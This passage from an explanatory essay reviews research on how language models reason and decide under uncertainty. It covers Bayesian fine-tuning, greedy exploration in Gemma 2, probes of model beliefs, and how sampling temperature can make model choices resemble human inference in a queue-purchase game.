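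Wrong guesses teach better than right answers, probably because the right answer in an early round depends on preferences the model can't yet know. Someone who picks a fast, direct, expensive flight may care about the time or about the stops. The Bayesian guess depends only on choices the model has also seen, so the model can learn a consistent rule from it.

This training might not fix the queue game. The flight task presents the user's choice as feedback, so the model doesn't have to notice that the choice is informative. The choice is also easy to interpret because the user picks the best flight, whereas the signal in a queue passes through several buyers, some of whom know nothing. Qiu and colleagues also leave open whether larger models, or models trained to reason, would benefit.

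Reasoning models may need this help less. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* compares models with optimal strategies on a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions. Extended reasoning greatly improved the models' conclusions but only modestly improved their choice of evidence to gather. If that carries over to purchases, a current model that ignores a queue is more likely to have overlooked it than to have got the arithmetic wrong.

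### Computing the right action and taking another

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* found that Gemma 2 models usually calculated correctly which option to try next, but often chose a different one. According to The Decoder's *Large language models often struggle with decision-making*, they did this in 58% of the cases with a correct calculation, or about half of all decisions.

In an example from *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Gemma 2 27B had to press the button with the highest score under a formula that favours untried buttons. It calculated that the untried buttons had infinite scores, but then wrote that the green button, which it had already tried, had the highest score. It wrote "We'll explore these later" about the others.

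Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning helped. The smallest model tried 12% more of the options, and its win rate at noughts and crosses against a random opponent rose from 15% to 75%. These results show more exploration and more wins, but they don't directly show that the model acted on its own calculations more often. Forcing the model to try every option once at the start, the simplest remedy the researchers tested, brought its performance close to the best possible.

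Another approach is to let a program make the final choice. Qiu and colleagues asked models to rate the user's preferences on a scale from 1 to 5, then calculated the best flight from the ratings. This generally worked better than asking the models for a recommendation. In the queue game, the model would estimate the chance of high value and software would compare the payoffs. But if the model answered 50%, the software would still refuse at three weeks.

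Training a model on the right answers can itself leave a gap between what it believes and how it acts. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) used probes to examine the two trained versions of Gemma. Probes are simple statistical tools that estimate a model's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. The researchers put these estimates into the Bayesian program's decision formula and checked how often the result matched the program's own recommendation.

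| Gemma 2 9B trained on | Model's own recommendation matches | Recommendation calculated from its decoded beliefs matches |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 69% | 78% |
| Bayesian guesses | 84% | 86% |

The version trained on correct answers had useful information that it didn't use in its recommendations. The researchers also altered each model's internal beliefs and tested whether its recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it shouldn't. The version trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77% on this test, while the other scored 52%, about chance level. So the choice of training examples affected how well the model used its beliefs to make recommendations, as well as the beliefs themselves.

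### Randomness that looks like inference

Qwen-32B did not show the empty-restaurant effect at its default temperature, but Zhang and colleagues obtained samples consistent with the human test results at higher temperatures. The model's instructions and training were unchanged, so it had not become better at interpreting a queue.

Raising the temperature can do this by magnifying small differences. When a model picks between two answers, temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. Suppose that at T = 1 the model orders 99.9% of the time with no informed buyers and 98% of the time when half may be informed. The odds are 999 to 1 and 49 to 1. At T = 4 they become about 5.6 to 1 and 2.6 to 1, so the model orders 85% and 73% of the time. The gap has grown from about 2 points, which a test could easily miss, to 12, in the same direction as the gap in people's choices. The original gap might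 come from an inference about earlier buyers, or just from a reaction to the mention of people who know more.

Averages are even easier to match. When nobody is informed, a buyer who tossed a coin at every wait would come within about 0.05 of people's overall purchase rate, closer than any model listed earlier except Qwen-7B.

Completion rates often dropped sharply at temperatures above 1.5, as the model stopped producing usable answers. Zhang and colleagues allowed three attempts at each answer and left out the runs that still failed, so the comparison with people covers only completed runs. The best settings also differed between experiments, and finding them required the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace.

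Research on exploration offers a way to separate noise from inference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, had models and people choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, and fitted a rule in which an option's appeal is

β × (estimated payoff + φ × uncertainty).

Someone may sample unfamiliar options because their choices are erratic (a low β) or because they deliberately try what they know least about (a high φ). Reasoning raised the models' deliberate exploration. It reached human levels in a simple task with two options, but not in a harder task with four options whose payoffs kept changing.

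Choices in the queue game could be fitted in a similar way, with two numbers. One would measure how erratic the buyer's choices are, like *k* in the logit rule, and the other would measure how much the buyer's estimate of quality changes with the wait when others may be informed. If a higher temperature changes only the first number, it only makes the model's choices more erratic. To get the model to use the signal, a remedy has to change the second number.
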